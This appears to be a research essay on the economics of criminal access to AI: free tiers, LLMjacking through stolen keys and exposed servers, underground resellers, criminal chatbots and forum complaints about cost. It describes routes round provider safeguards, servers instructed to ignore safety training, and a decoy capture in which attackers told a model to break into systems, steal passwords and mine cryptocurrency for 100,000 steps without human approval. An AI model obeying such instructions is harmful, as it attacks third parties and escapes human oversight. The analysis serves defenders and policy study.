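Many providers let people use some models for free, up to a limit. Among those Fishbein surveyed, one allowed about a million tokens a day on most of its free models and another only 200,000. The provider that verified phone numbers allowed a billion tokens a month. These limits apply to each account, so someone who opens ten accounts gets ten times the allowance. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes criminals exploiting free trials to sell AI at a discount.

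A million tokens a day is plenty for fraud. One account could write 10,000 scam emails in four days, not counting the text the model has to read. A network attack that needs 100 million tokens would take the same account more than three months.

The billion-token allowance would cover ten such attacks, but the free models may not be good enough to carry them out. Fishbein gives sizes for some of them, ranging from 8 to 235 billion weights, far fewer than GLM-5.3 has. Even GLM-5.2, which is larger than these free models, failed to finish AISI's simulated attack.

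Opening accounts also takes time, so a free allowance lowers the offender's compute bill (*c*) but raises the other costs (*k*). At the average price AISI paid for GLM-5.2, an allowance of a million tokens a day would be worth 46 cents a day. If setting up an account takes ten minutes and the offender's time is worth $15 an hour, the account costs $2.50 and has to last six days before it saves any money. Opening accounts makes more sense for someone who has no money than for a group that pays salaries.

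At least one piece of malware, the data stealer LameHug, has relied on a free allowance. It sends requests to a hosted model with 32 billion weights and uses the replies to explore the infected computer. Ukrainian officials have tentatively linked LameHug to Russian state hackers, who could presumably have paid. A free account may have appealed to them because it requires no payment details.

### How Intezer ranks the routes

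Fishbein worked with Eran Segal of the security company Kodem to score five ways of getting access to a model on a scale from 0 to 5, where higher scores are better for the attacker. The table leaves out a fifth score, for how well the model can work with other software.

| Route | Few refusals | Capability | Token quota | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models sold on criminal forums | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
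| Frontier models paid for through an intermediary | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Free allowances | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Stolen or leaked API keys | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Other people's unprotected AI servers | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Fishbein judges unprotected servers the most durable route, because only they get the top rating for both refusals and quota. Nobody monitors the prompts, and the owner often doesn't notice the extra use. Paying through an intermediary gives access to the strongest models, but those models refuse some requests and the account may not last.

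The scores are expert judgements, and Fishbein did not measure how long access by each route lasted. The low quota for stolen keys comes from a search of files submitted to a malware-scanning service, where about 99.5 percent of the keys no longer worked. Many of those files were old, so the result is weak evidence about recently stolen keys.

The five routes do not include renting GPUs. On the same scale, a rented server would probably score about the same as an unprotected one on refusals, because the renter also chooses the model. It could score better on capability, because the renter can pay for a machine big enough to run a stronger model, but it would score much worse on cost.

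### What a ban costs

Losing an account costs the offender whatever work was unfinished, and long jobs suffer most. Let *b* be the chance of a ban in any given hour and *n* the number of hours the job needs. If every ban means starting again from the beginning, the expected number of hours is

(1 / (1 − *b*)ⁿ − 1) / *b*

With a 10 percent chance of a ban each hour, a one-hour job takes 1.1 hours on average, a 12-hour job takes 25 hours and a 24-hour job takes 115 hours. On the rented server in the example, bans would raise the average cost of the 24-hour job from about $530 to $2,500. The offender would also lose eleven or twelve accounts before finishing, and replacing each one would take time and might leave another payment record.

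The 10 percent is only an illustration, and an offender who saves the agent's progress would lose less to a ban. Bans do little to stop someone writing scam emails, because every email finished before the ban is still usable. But bans could make a long intrusion attempt unprofitable, even when tokens are cheap.

### Documented abuse of rented computing

Criminals have abused rented computing, though the clearest case involves cryptocurrency rather than AI. In December 2024, Charles Parks of Nebraska pleaded guilty to wire fraud after taking more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud companies without paying. He had opened accounts under various names and persuaded the companies to give him larger computing allowances and defer his bills. He used the computing to mine cryptocurrency worth nearly $1 million.

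If Parks had paid list price for the computing power, the scheme would have lost about $2.5 million. That cost would have stopped him if the companies had demanded payment in advance, but he only had to keep the accounts open until the bills came due.

It is harder to tell how often criminals rent GPUs to run AI models. Fishbein lists five malware families that use a language model during an attack, one of them a university prototype. Two contain API keys, LameHug uses a free service, and the other two use a model or AI tools on the infected computer. None is known to use a rented GPU, but that does not mean renting is rare. An offender who rented a server to write phishing emails would not appear in a list of malware, and the victims would see only the emails.

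## Hijacked cloud accounts and exposed AI servers

Some offenders use AI that someone else pays for. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) that power chatbots. A thief may take over a company's account with a cloud or AI provider, leaving the company with the bill. Or the thief may find a model running on a server that the owner has left open to the internet. That owner pays for the hardware and electricity but gets no bill for each use, and may never notice the theft.

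Most reports of LLMjacking come from companies that sell protection against it. These companies have a commercial reason to stress the danger, and the incidents that customers hire them to investigate are probably worse than average.

### How a hijacking unfolds

The published incidents follow a similar pattern. A thief obtains a key or login, often because its owner exposed it by accident or malware stole it. The thief checks whether it works and which models it unlocks, then tries to gain wider permissions. The thief uses the models or sells access to others until the owner or the provider notices.

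CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, includes a case from May in which a thief used a company's cloud account to reach AI models. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the thief had a long-lasting key to the account, but the account did not at first give access to the models. The thief gained wider permissions, completed the steps needed to use the models, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before automatic limits slowed the traffic. The requests varied in size and went to several models, and CrowdStrike thinks many came from customers of a resale service.

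A company does not have to use AI to become a victim. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated several cases in which the thief used AI services that the victim had never switched on.

### How large the bills are

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, 2026) describes fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that thieves ran up more than $100,000 in a single day on some victims' accounts, and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before the thieves lost access.

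Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported similar losses in August 2026. In some of its cases, thieves connected stolen keys to a resale service within minutes, and the charges came to nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of getting the money back.

In one of Google's cases, a thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) links the same thief to a bill of nearly $1 million. That bill probably built up over more than eight hours, because 500,000 calls would have to cost about $2 each to reach $1 million. Unit 42 says that resale services can make tens of millions of calls a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, or roughly a cent per call. At that price, 500,000 calls would cost about $5,000,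 though some calls cost far more than a cent, especially when an agent rereads a long record of its work.

CrowdStrike did not publish a bill for its May case. At a cent each, the 200,000 requests would have cost about $2,000. The number of requests is better evidence of how fast a thief can work than of how much the victim loses.

Earlier figures were estimates of potential losses. Sysdig, the security company that coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, calculated that an undiscovered attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The calculation assumed that attackers would use the models as heavily as they could, according to GBHackers (2024). In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day because newer models such as Claude 3 Opus cost more to use.

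The use that Sysdig recorded in 2024 probably cost much less than its worst case. In the busiest period, three hours in July, attackers made 61,000 requests. One request in its published logs used 76 tokens, which cost about a tenth of a cent at the time. If all the requests had been that small, the total would have been less than $60. Many were probably longer, but even at a cent each they would have cost only $610. By 2026, however, Google was reporting actual charges of more than $100,000 in a day, so at least some companies had faced costs as high as Sysdig's worst case.

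### Why the victim's bill is not the thief's gain

A thief who resells access has to offer a large discount. The service that Google linked to the bill of nearly $1 million charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use, so it would have needed almost 17,000 monthly payments to take in as much as the victim lost.

People also use more of something when it is free or nearly free. About 95 percent of the prompts that Sysdig examined in 2024 were for role-playing conversations, most of them sexual. Another user, at a Russian university, seemed to be working on a student project. Few of these people would have paid full price for what they used, so the bill was much higher than what the access was worth to them.

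A thief who uses the model personally gains the value of the work or the price of buying the same access, whichever is lower. Suppose a gang uses a stolen account for a $425 attempt to break into a network. If the gang would otherwise have paid for the attempt, it saves $425. If it expected to earn only $100 from the attempt before compute costs, it gains $100, while the victim still loses $425.

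CrowdStrike uses the term "cost harvesting" for deliberately running up a company's AI bill. When an attacker does this to hurt the company, the size of the bill is a fair measure of success. According to Sugue, Google investigated an attacker who watched the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing.

The bill overstates the gain, but a stolen account can still give an offender a lot of computing power. The 200 network attacks a year in the earlier example would cost $85,000, less than some of Google's victims lost in one day. That would be a modest saving for a crew as rich as Conti, but a stolen account could let a small-time forum offender run a campaign they could never have paid for.

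The thief still has to deal with the provider's guardrails, though, because the models are the same ones that paying customers use.

### How long a stolen key works

Fishbein found that about 99.5 percent of the keys in files from a malware-scanning service no longer worked, based on a single check of 647 keys. Most of the files were Android apps whose developers had left keys in them. The researchers tested the keys by contacting each provider, without sending the models any prompts.

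Only three keys worked, all of them for Google's Gemini models and from recently submitted files. Fishbein suspects that AI companies search the same collection and cancel any keys they find there. If so, the result mainly applies to keys exposed in places that the companies search.

The check also allows a rough estimate of how long a key lasts. If keys enter the collection at a steady rate, then

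share still working = average working life / length of the collection period

Three of 647 is 0.46 percent. If the files had arrived over two years, the average working life would be about 3.4 days. The two-year period is an assumption, and with only three working keys, the true average could be from less than a day to about ten days.

Three or four days is long enough for many crimes. The simulated network attack in the rental example above took less than six hours. If keys last 3.4 days on average and fail at a constant rate, 86 percent of those working now will still work in 12 hours, and 75 percent in 24. A reseller, by contrast, needs a constant supply of new keys to keep serving customers.

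Keys stolen privately may last longer, because the issuer cannot find them in a public collection. Some of Google's victims must have lost control for days if their charges reached $1 million at around $100,000 a day. How long a theft lasts also depends on how heavily the thief uses the account. A single $425 attack could go unnoticed in a large company's monthly bill, while a reseller with thousands of customers causes a sudden jump in charges that the victim's accountants or the provider can see. Investigators therefore probably see the cases of heavy use, and lighter use by individual offenders may be more common than the reports suggest.

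### Servers left open to the internet

The largest survey of exposed AI servers comes from SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. They looked for publicly accessible computers running one popular program for open-weight models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) puts China's share at just over 30 percent.

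Far fewer than 175,000 servers were available at any one time. The researchers saw 36 percent of them only once. About 23,000, or 13 percent, turned up more than 100 times and accounted for three-quarters of all sightings. About 5,000 of the 175,000 were both capable and reliable, and these were online 87 percent of the time on average.

Those 5,000 servers support Fishbein's view that unguarded servers are the most durable way to get free AI. A server that stays open for months is far more dependable than a key that stops working within days. But SentinelLABS measured only whether the servers were reachable, not how many of them criminals used or how long an owner would take to notice a heavy user.

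Most of the servers also ran small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, and most models were compressed to half a byte per weight to fit on ordinary hardware. If one such server produces 20 tokens a second, it could write 10,000 emails of 300 words in less than three days, which is enough for a fraudster.

However, its output would be worth little at market prices. The server would produce about 440 million tokens if it ran for 87 percent of the 293 days. Those tokens would be worth about $90 at the average price AISI paid in its hacking tests, which was 20 cents per million. If all 5,000 of the best servers each handled one request at a time, their combined output would only match that of 29 H100s at full speed, which cost about $80 an hour in total to rent in October 2026.

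For most offenders, privacy is probably a better reason than cost to use an exposed server. No company reads the prompts or asks for payment details, and the offender can often choose a model that refuses nothing. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers whose standing instructions told the model to ignore its safety training. More than half of the servers were on the kind of telecom networks that serve homes and small offices. Investigators can struggle to identify the owners of such machines, let alone the people misusing them.

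A few exposed servers are much more useful because they let anyone who reaches them use frontier models. Fishbein and Eran Segal scanned about 4,500 computers that ran eleven kinds of AI software. About 24 percent of the servers running one kind passed requests on to paid services from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, using keys that still worked. The owner of such a server gets the bill, as the victim of a stolen key does, and has the same chance to notice it.

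The scan also found open servers running software that generates images and video. Together they had about 4.3 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold ten compressed copies of GLM-5.3. But that memory was spread over many machines, which a thief could not easily combine to run one large model.

### What visitors do with an open server

Researchers study the misuse of unprotected AI servers by setting up decoys that look like them and record what visitors send. An internet scanning service found one decoy within three hours, according to Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them*. The decoy received more than 113,000 requests in the following month, and 23 percent of them, or roughly 870 a day, were attempts to find or exploit AI software. Techzine reports a similar rate from decoys run by the company Pillar Security, which recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January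 2026, or 972 a day.

Such counts show that many people are looking for open servers. They are a poor guide to the number of offenders, because one person with a scanning program can send thousands of requests. Some visitors may also be researchers running their own surveys.

In June 2026, Sysdig watched someone use an open server to run a tool that looks for weaknesses in computer systems and tries to break in. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes about 15 hours of sessions over several days, during which the developer repeatedly rewrote parts of the tool and added new ones. Every target was a practice system on a private network. Clark accepts that the developer may have had a lawful purpose, although using the server without permission was still illegal.

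Clark argues that stolen compute is bringing the cost of automated attacks close to zero, but in this case the cost was already close to zero. The tool mostly requested models small enough to run on a single H100, which would have cost about $41 to rent for 15 hours at the October price. The developer may have used stolen compute because they couldn't afford even that, but wanting to stay anonymous is at least as good an explanation.

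A more ambitious attempt reached a decoy run by the security company Symantec that summer. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the attackers sent instructions for a model to find new targets, break into them, steal passwords and install software for mining cryptocurrency. They told the model to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. The decoy had no real model behind it, so the instructions show what the attackers wanted to do but not whether it would have worked.

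It probably would not have worked well on a typical exposed server. If each step took 200 tokens of output, a server producing 20 tokens a second would need more than 11 days to generate all the output. The models on most of these servers are also much weaker than GLM-5.2, which failed to finish AISI's simulated network attack. An exposed server that passes requests to a frontier model could do the work faster and better, but the provider would charge the owner for every step and could block the requests.

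Three more operators appeared on decoys run by Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, between March and May 2026. One directed an automated hacking tool at a real French auction site, but the decoy blocked the attempt. Another loaded 150 hacking tools without naming a target. The third was setting up an AI assistant to analyse how websites work. None of the cases from Sysdig, Symantec or Zenity includes a victim whom the attackers harmed with a hijacked model.

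### What a stolen GPU-hour earns

Before thieves stole computing power for AI, they stole it to mine cryptocurrency, which is called cryptojacking. Miners earn coins by doing calculations that help run a currency's ledger. Mining is rarely profitable on rented computers, so it suits thieves, who don't pay for the computers they use.

Researchers have measured revenue from cryptojacking more thoroughly than revenue from LLMjacking. In 2019, Sergio Pastrana and Guillermo Suarez-Tangil examined about 1.2 million malicious mining programs and extracted the addresses that received the earnings. Many mining pools, which combine the work of many computers and share the proceeds, publish what they pay to each address. From these records, the researchers linked the malware to more than 4 percent of all circulating Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be hard to trace. The coins were worth more than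 $50 million. A few campaigns earned millions of dollars each, while most earned very little.

That was the total over several years, so cryptojacking brought in far less than ransomware, whose victims paid at least $820 million in 2025 alone. There is no similar total for LLMjacking, because resellers do not publish their sales and the victims' bills are a poor measure of what the thieves earn.

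The table shows more clearly how the two crimes differ by comparing what a thief can earn in an hour from one stolen H100. For mining, I assume $1 a day, roughly what a fast gaming card could earn after Ethereum, until then the main currency mined on GPUs, stopped using miners in 2022. For resale, I assume the thief offers the October rental price of $2.74 at 80 percent off. The last row uses the earlier phishing example, in which tailoring 10,000 emails took 125 GPU-hours and brought in an extra $4,000.

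| Use of the stolen hour | What it brings the thief | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Mining cryptocurrency | 4 cents | Almost nothing |
| Renting out the GPU at 80 percent off | 55 cents | Finding customers |
| Running AI jobs instead of renting a GPU | Up to $2.74 saved | The amount of work to do |
| Tailoring phishing emails | $32 before other costs | Victims, accounts and money laundering |

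The $32 overstates the benefit of stealing the GPU. A fraudster who expected to make $32 an hour could rent the same chip for $2.74 an hour and still make a large profit, so stealing it saves only $2.74 an hour. Theft is worth more to someone who cannot afford to rent one or cannot pay without revealing who they are.

On these estimates, mining is the least profitable use of a stolen H100. Even if mining paid ten times as much as the table assumes, it would bring in about 42 cents an hour, less than the 55 cents from renting the GPU out.

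This fits Google's expectation, reported by Muncaster, that criminals will come to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking. Morin (2026) goes further in *LLMjacking*, calling the practice "the new cryptomining". Mining on GPUs used to pay better than it does now. Charles Parks, a Nebraska man, took more than $3.5 million worth of cloud computing and used it to mine nearly $1 million, or about 28 cents for each dollar of computing. On the table's figures, a miner would now earn less than 2 cents per dollar of rent.

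Attackers still hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike reports that some did so by exploiting flaws in AI server software, and that financially motivated activity in cloud systems, including mining and LLM abuse, rose 171 percent in the year to June 2026. A miner needs no customers and no plan for a further crime, because a mining pool pays for whatever work the machine does. A thief who controls a thousand GPUs may not have enough AI work to keep ten of them busy, but can mine on all of them at once.

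The type of access also limits what a thief can run. A stolen API key lets a thief use a model but not run mining software. Many hacked machines are too weak to run a useful language model but can mine Monero, which works on ordinary processors. The day after Symantec's decoy received the attack instructions, it received a mining script that seemed to be written for security-camera servers, which are often this weak.

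## Underground markets that resell AI access

A thief with more stolen AI access than they can use can sell the rest, and the buyer needs neither hardware nor the skill to steal. Sharing a rented server also lowers each person's cost, without any theft. At the October 2026 price, renting the eight-GPU server in the earlier example for a month would cost about $15,800, and at full speed it would produce roughly 62 billion tokens. If 900 customers split the rent, each would pay $18 and could use up to 69 million tokens. Okta found about that many customers actively using one reseller. Renting the same server alone for a single weekend would cost $1,050.

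### Earlier markets for criminal services

Criminals rented computing power from each other long before they wanted it for AI. In *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Juan Caballero and colleagues studied services that put a customer's malicious software on other people's computers for a fee. A thousand infections cost $100 to $180 in the United States and Britain, and $7 or $8 in the cheapest regions. Of the 20 most common families of malicious software, 12 spread through these services, so their makers could leave distribution to specialists.

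Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, were also for hire. Brett Stone-Gross and colleagues reported in 2011 that spam sellers charged $100 to $500 to send a million emails. Other services sold denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Mohammad Karami and colleagues found in 2016 that three of these services had more than 6,000 subscribers, who had launched over 600,000 attacks.

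Many sellers were unreliable, though. Ariana Mirian and colleagues (2019) posed as customers of 27 services that offered to break into email accounts. Ten never replied, twelve replied but never attempted an attack, and five attempted one. Rolf van Wegberg and colleagues (2018) studied eight anonymous online markets and found that criminals could buy only some of the parts they needed for a crime, often in modest volumes.

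Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft Research explained why such markets might disappoint buyers in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). They looked at chat channels where people sold stolen credit card numbers for a few dollars each. Buyers can't tell a good card from a worthless one, so they will pay only what an average card is worth. That price is too low for honest sellers, who leave, and the share of cheats grows. Herley and Florêncio also asked why anyone would sell a card with $2,000 on it for a few dollars instead of spending the money. They concluded that open markets sell little of value, and that skilled offenders avoid the cheats by trading within groups they trust. Adding up advertised prices would therefore greatly exaggerate such a market's value.

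This argument applies less well to stolen AI access than to stolen cards. A thief can spend $2,000 from a card but has little personal use for a million dollars' worth of tokens, and the access may stop working within days. Selling the surplus at 90 percent off makes sense because the thief would otherwise get nothing for it. The buyer can also test a key in seconds, though not how long the key will last.

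The argument is more convincing for AI sold as a hacking tool. Someone whose AI could reliably break into companies would probably earn far more by using it than by renting it out for $60 a month. Ransomware suppliers do let other people use effective tools, but they usually take a share of each ransom. They therefore earn money only if the tool works, while a seller who charges a flat fee in advance gets paid even if it doesn't.

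### Mainstream models at a discount

Resellers mostly offer the same models that legitimate customers use, such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. According to Tredger, a lawful plan costs $100 to $250 a month, while the pooled service that Google investigated costs $60. Google believes the service needs stolen keys to make a profit at that price. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), by researchers at Pillar Security, describes a marketplace with discounts of 40 to 60 percent, and other sellers advertise larger discounts.

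| What is for sale | Advertised discount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled service with unlimited use | 40–76% | Tredger, from Google's research |
| Access through a marketplace | 40–60% | Cohen and Fogel |
| Grey-market tokens and monthly plans | 70–90% at times | Okta |
| Official API keys on a criminal forum | 80% | ReliaQuest |
| Access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Up to 97% | Google, in the Financial Times |

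The 97 percent figure comes from a Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group. PYMNTS's *AI Access Becomes New Commodity for Cybercriminals* (2026) dates the Financial Times report to September 27, 2026. *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, by 龙 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the figure to Google's researchers and gives it as the largest discount they found, so it is a poor guide to what buyers usually pay.

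All five discounts are based on asking prices, and none of the sources reports how many people paid those prices. Sellers also compare their prices with different baselines. The pooled service promises unlimited use, but lawful plans have limits, so a heavy user might save more than 76 percent if the promise were true.

Hultquist argues that cheap access gives attackers an economic advantage, because defenders pay full price for the same computing power. The size of that advantage depends on how much of an attack's cost is compute. A 60 percent discount would reduce the compute bill for a $425 network attack to $170, and a 97 percent discount would reduce it to $13. But the attacker also pays $439 for access to the victim, which these discounts don't reduce, so the total would fall from $864 to $609 with the smaller discount and $452 with the larger.

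### How resellers are organised

Muncaster reports that Google has started to see one group of criminals obtain AI access and another sell it. The sellers run what Google calls "LLM mixers", which combine access from many sources and send each customer's requests to whichever source is available. Customers deal with one service and don't need to know where the access came from.

Cohen and Fogel describe three roles in the operation they studied. One party searched for exposed AI servers, another tested what the servers could do, and a marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers. The tests typically followed the searches by two to eight hours, which suggests coordination, but Cohen and Fogel note that the testers might instead have watched public scan results. The three roles may therefore be less closely connected than Cohen and Fogel's phrase "supply chain" implies.

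A new reseller needs to write little software. Unit 42 found that many of these services run on a few free programs that handle billing and pass requests to the right model. A seller's main problem is finding cheap access, since buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount loses money.

Some resellers rely on promotional credits as well as theft. Okta found that the reseller with nearly 900 active users collected $100 credits from a cloud company. If each customer used $50 worth of AI a month, the reseller would need 450 new credits every month. Start-up programmes offer much larger credits, up to $350,000 from Google and $100,000 from Anthropic. At the same rate of use, one $350,000 credit would supply 900 customers for nearly eight months.

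Such credits give AI companies a reason to check new customers carefully. In one month, Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for free trials at one AI video company, all from 251 internet addresses, an average of about 14 a day from each address. Okta does not say how many succeeded.

### Models sold as criminal tools

Other sellers claim to have an AI built for crime. Lin and colleagues studied 212 of these offerings in 2023 for *Malla* (2024) and found that they relied on eight underlying models. Of the 212, 198 were projects hosted on public platforms for sharing chatbots, not commercial services in the usual sense. The best-known commercial product took in about $28,000 in two months.

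The researchers could often identify the underlying model from a product's code or web page. For three services, they instead trained a program to recognise models by their answers to 20 malicious requests. The program scored 87 percent on two standard measures of accuracy, so some of the identifications could be wrong.

Sellers were still repackaging mainstream models in 2026. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examined a product whose sellers denied that it relied on another company's AI. The product's published code listed Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the main model and other companies' models for some tasks. The product also identified itself as Grok when asked, but ThreatDown treats that as weaker evidence because an operator can make a chatbot give any answer.

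The product's subscriptions cost from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800, or 5 to 6.5 cents a message. Customers could also pay 10 cents for each message. A 300-word letter from GPT-4.1 would cost about a third of a cent. The product's messages may be longer and can include a web search, but customers are probably still paying well above the normal price of the underlying AI.

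ThreatDown argues that public safety increasingly depends on frontier AI being too expensive for criminals, and presents the $12.99 subscription as a sign that they can afford it. But an ordinary chatbot subscription costs about $20, so basic access was already cheap. The product's main attraction is its promise not to refuse requests. Even at 2,000 tokens per message, its 200 messages a month would total only 400,000 tokens, far too few for a network attack that uses tens of millions.

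The markup would not necessarily stop a fraudster. At 10 cents per message, writing 10,000 scam emails with one message each would cost $1,000. That is about thirty times the cost with GPT-4.1, but a quarter of the extra $4,000 that tailored emails brought in under the earlier assumptions.

Few people seem to buy these products. The site that ThreatDown examined claimed 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of eight each. If every message had cost 10 cents, its total sales would have been $1,840. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate such figures, so the true total may be lower.

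The evidence about another service is better because its code leaked. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes a study of the service by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid. Those who paid got an open-weight model from Mistral, instructed to act as if it had no restrictions. The service advertised automated hacking functions that did not exist, and it mostly repeated information from public security articles.

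Buyers learn little about a product from a popular name. The creator of the best-known criminal chatbot shut it down in August 2023, but other sellers kept using its name. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) says that the later versions share none of the original code and are often mainstream models with new instructions. Rapid7 considers many products short-lived or deceptive, though some offer working AI with fewer restrictions. The most expensive systems cost thousands of dollars and may connect to other criminal tools, but Rapid7 cautions that prices are unstable.

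### Who buys from resellers

Many of the resellers' customers are not criminals in any ordinary sense. According to Unit 42, buyers are often software developers who want cheap AI. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes researchers who turn to unofficial services because the official ones are expensive or unavailable in their countries. Okta thinks it highly likely that people in China use resellers to reach American models they cannot get directly. It adds that some buyers may not realise at first that they are breaking the provider's rules, because the resellers' websites look legitimate.

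None of these sources estimates what share of buyers use the access for crime. Someone who buys on a criminal forum is more likely to intend a crime than someone who buys on a shopping site, but a forum member may want help with ordinary programming, and fraudsters can use shopping sites too. The prompts would be better evidence, although a request to translate a letter or fix code can look the same whatever its purpose. Sysdig found in 2024 that about 95 percent of prompts were for role-playing, so it would be misleading to count every user of stolen access as a cybercriminal.

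When a provider bans a reseller's account, fraudsters and programmers looking for lower prices both lose access, but they can regain it through another account.

Offenders have to trust the reseller. Unit 42 warns that a reseller can read customers' requests and search them for valuable information. An offender who wants to avoid monitoring by an AI company could therefore end up sending evidence of a crime to another criminal, who might sell it or use it for blackmail.

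### Substituted models and cancelled accounts

A reseller can cheat by advertising one model and supplying a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 widely used unofficial services and compared them with official ones. The researchers tested how well the models answered and used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from patterns in its output. They found frequent failures, including substituted models and false claims about which model a customer was using. The services they chose were not necessarily criminal, so the results don't show how common substitution is on criminal forums.

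Secretly substituting a cheaper model can be very profitable. AISI's price for a 100-million-token run was about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A reseller who offered Opus at 60 percent off would charge $34 for such a run. If they used DeepSeek instead, they could keep nearly $33 without stealing any access.

How much the substitution matters to an offender depends on the crime. A fraudster may not notice or care, because even a small model can write a convincing email. Someone trying to break into a network could pay for a model capable of the whole attack and get a weaker one that never finishes it. In the earlier test, the discount lowers the compute bill (*c*), but the substitution also lowers the chance of success (*p*).

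Bans are a problem even when the reseller is honest. According to 龙, some sellers promise to replace a banned account for free. A reseller can also pool many keys so that customers keep access when one fails. If keys last 3.4 days on average, as estimated earlier, each has about a 25 percent chance of failing within a day. If ten keys failed independently, the chance of losing them all in one day would be about one in a million, but a provider that discovers the operation may cancel many keys at once.

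Recommendations from other users offer some protection against dishonest sellers, but they can be fake. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two newcomers selling AI access who quickly attracted interest and endorsements, though Sophos did not check whether their services worked. Some forums also have procedures for settling disputes, which the chat channels that Herley and Florêncio studied largely lacked. Sophos found complaints against the seller of an AI crime tool, but these seemed to have been resolved and the seller stayed in business.

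### The price after allowing for cheats

A buyer who loses money to several sellers before finding a working service pays more than the advertised price. Let *P* be the monthly price, *q* the share of sellers who take the money and deliver nothing, and *n* the number of months that a working service lasts. A buyer who picks sellers at random makes *q*/(1 − *q*) wasted payments on average before finding one who delivers. If only a share *f* of requests goes to the advertised model, and the rest are worthless to the buyer, the effective monthly price is

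*P* × (1 + *q* / ((1 − *q*)*n*)) / *f*

The table applies this formula to the $60 pooled service and to a $200 plan sold at 97 percent off, or $6. The rates of cheating are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for AI resellers. In the study of email break-ins, 22 of the 27 services made no attempt to break in, but not all of them necessarily took money.

| Sellers who deliver nothing | Working service lasts | Requests sent to the advertised model | Effective price of $60 service | Effective price of $6 plan |
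|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any length of time | All | $60 | $6 |
| Half | 6 months | All | $70 | $7 |
| Half | 1 month | All | $120 | $12 |
| Half | 1 month | 60% | $200 | $20 |
| Nine in ten | 1 month | 60% | $1,000 | $100 |

Cheating by sellers adds little to the price when a working service lasts, because the buyer has to search only once, but it adds much more if services keep disappearing. If half the sellers cheat and a working service lasts one month, the $60 plan effectively costs more than the cheapest lawful plan. If 40 percent of requests also go to the wrong model, it effectively costs as much as a $200 plan.

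The $6 plan is cheaper than the lawful one even in the worst case in the table. But its very low price may attract more cheats, and each purchase also takes the offender time. If nine in ten sellers cheat, finding a working service takes ten purchases on average. The payments total $60, and if each purchase takes an hour, valued at $15 as before, the time adds $150. If the service then lasts one month, that month costs $210, slightly more than the $200 lawful plan, even if every request goes to the right model.

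## What offenders say and do about the cost of AI

If the price of compute were the main thing keeping offenders from using AI, they would complain about price more than anything else, pick the cheapest model that could do the job, and make good use of any free access they got. Researchers can check much of this, because many offenders discuss their tools on forums that anyone can join.

### Complaints about cost on the forums

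The largest check so far is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely.

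Hughes and colleagues drew 600 threads at random, half from the whole collection and half from topics that a program had identified. An open-weight model selected the other 2,603 as discussions of AI-assisted coding, but about a fifth of them were irrelevant. The researchers warn that the model-selected threads also make coding look more common than it is, and that the random ones better reflect how forum members use AI.

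The study passed peer review for a workshop in June 2026, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. The researchers then extended it to 10 July, so the workshop's reviewers cannot have seen the extension. For that extension, the researchers read 575 threads from a collection that had grown to 175,290.

Many users in these discussions hit their usage limits quickly and look for cheap premium accounts, which other members resell. There are also many requests for free access to chatbots that sellers advertise for crime. One programmer expected to run out of API credits within a day if AI worked on a large program unsupervised, but said not trusting the results was the bigger worry.

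These complaints mostly concern how much people can use AI rather than whether they can use it at all. From January 2026, many forum members took up Claude for coding, much as legitimate programmers did, although some open-weight models cost far less. They also discussed running models offline, mainly because the guardrails on those models were easier to defeat. They found offline models slower, less capable and demanding on hardware.

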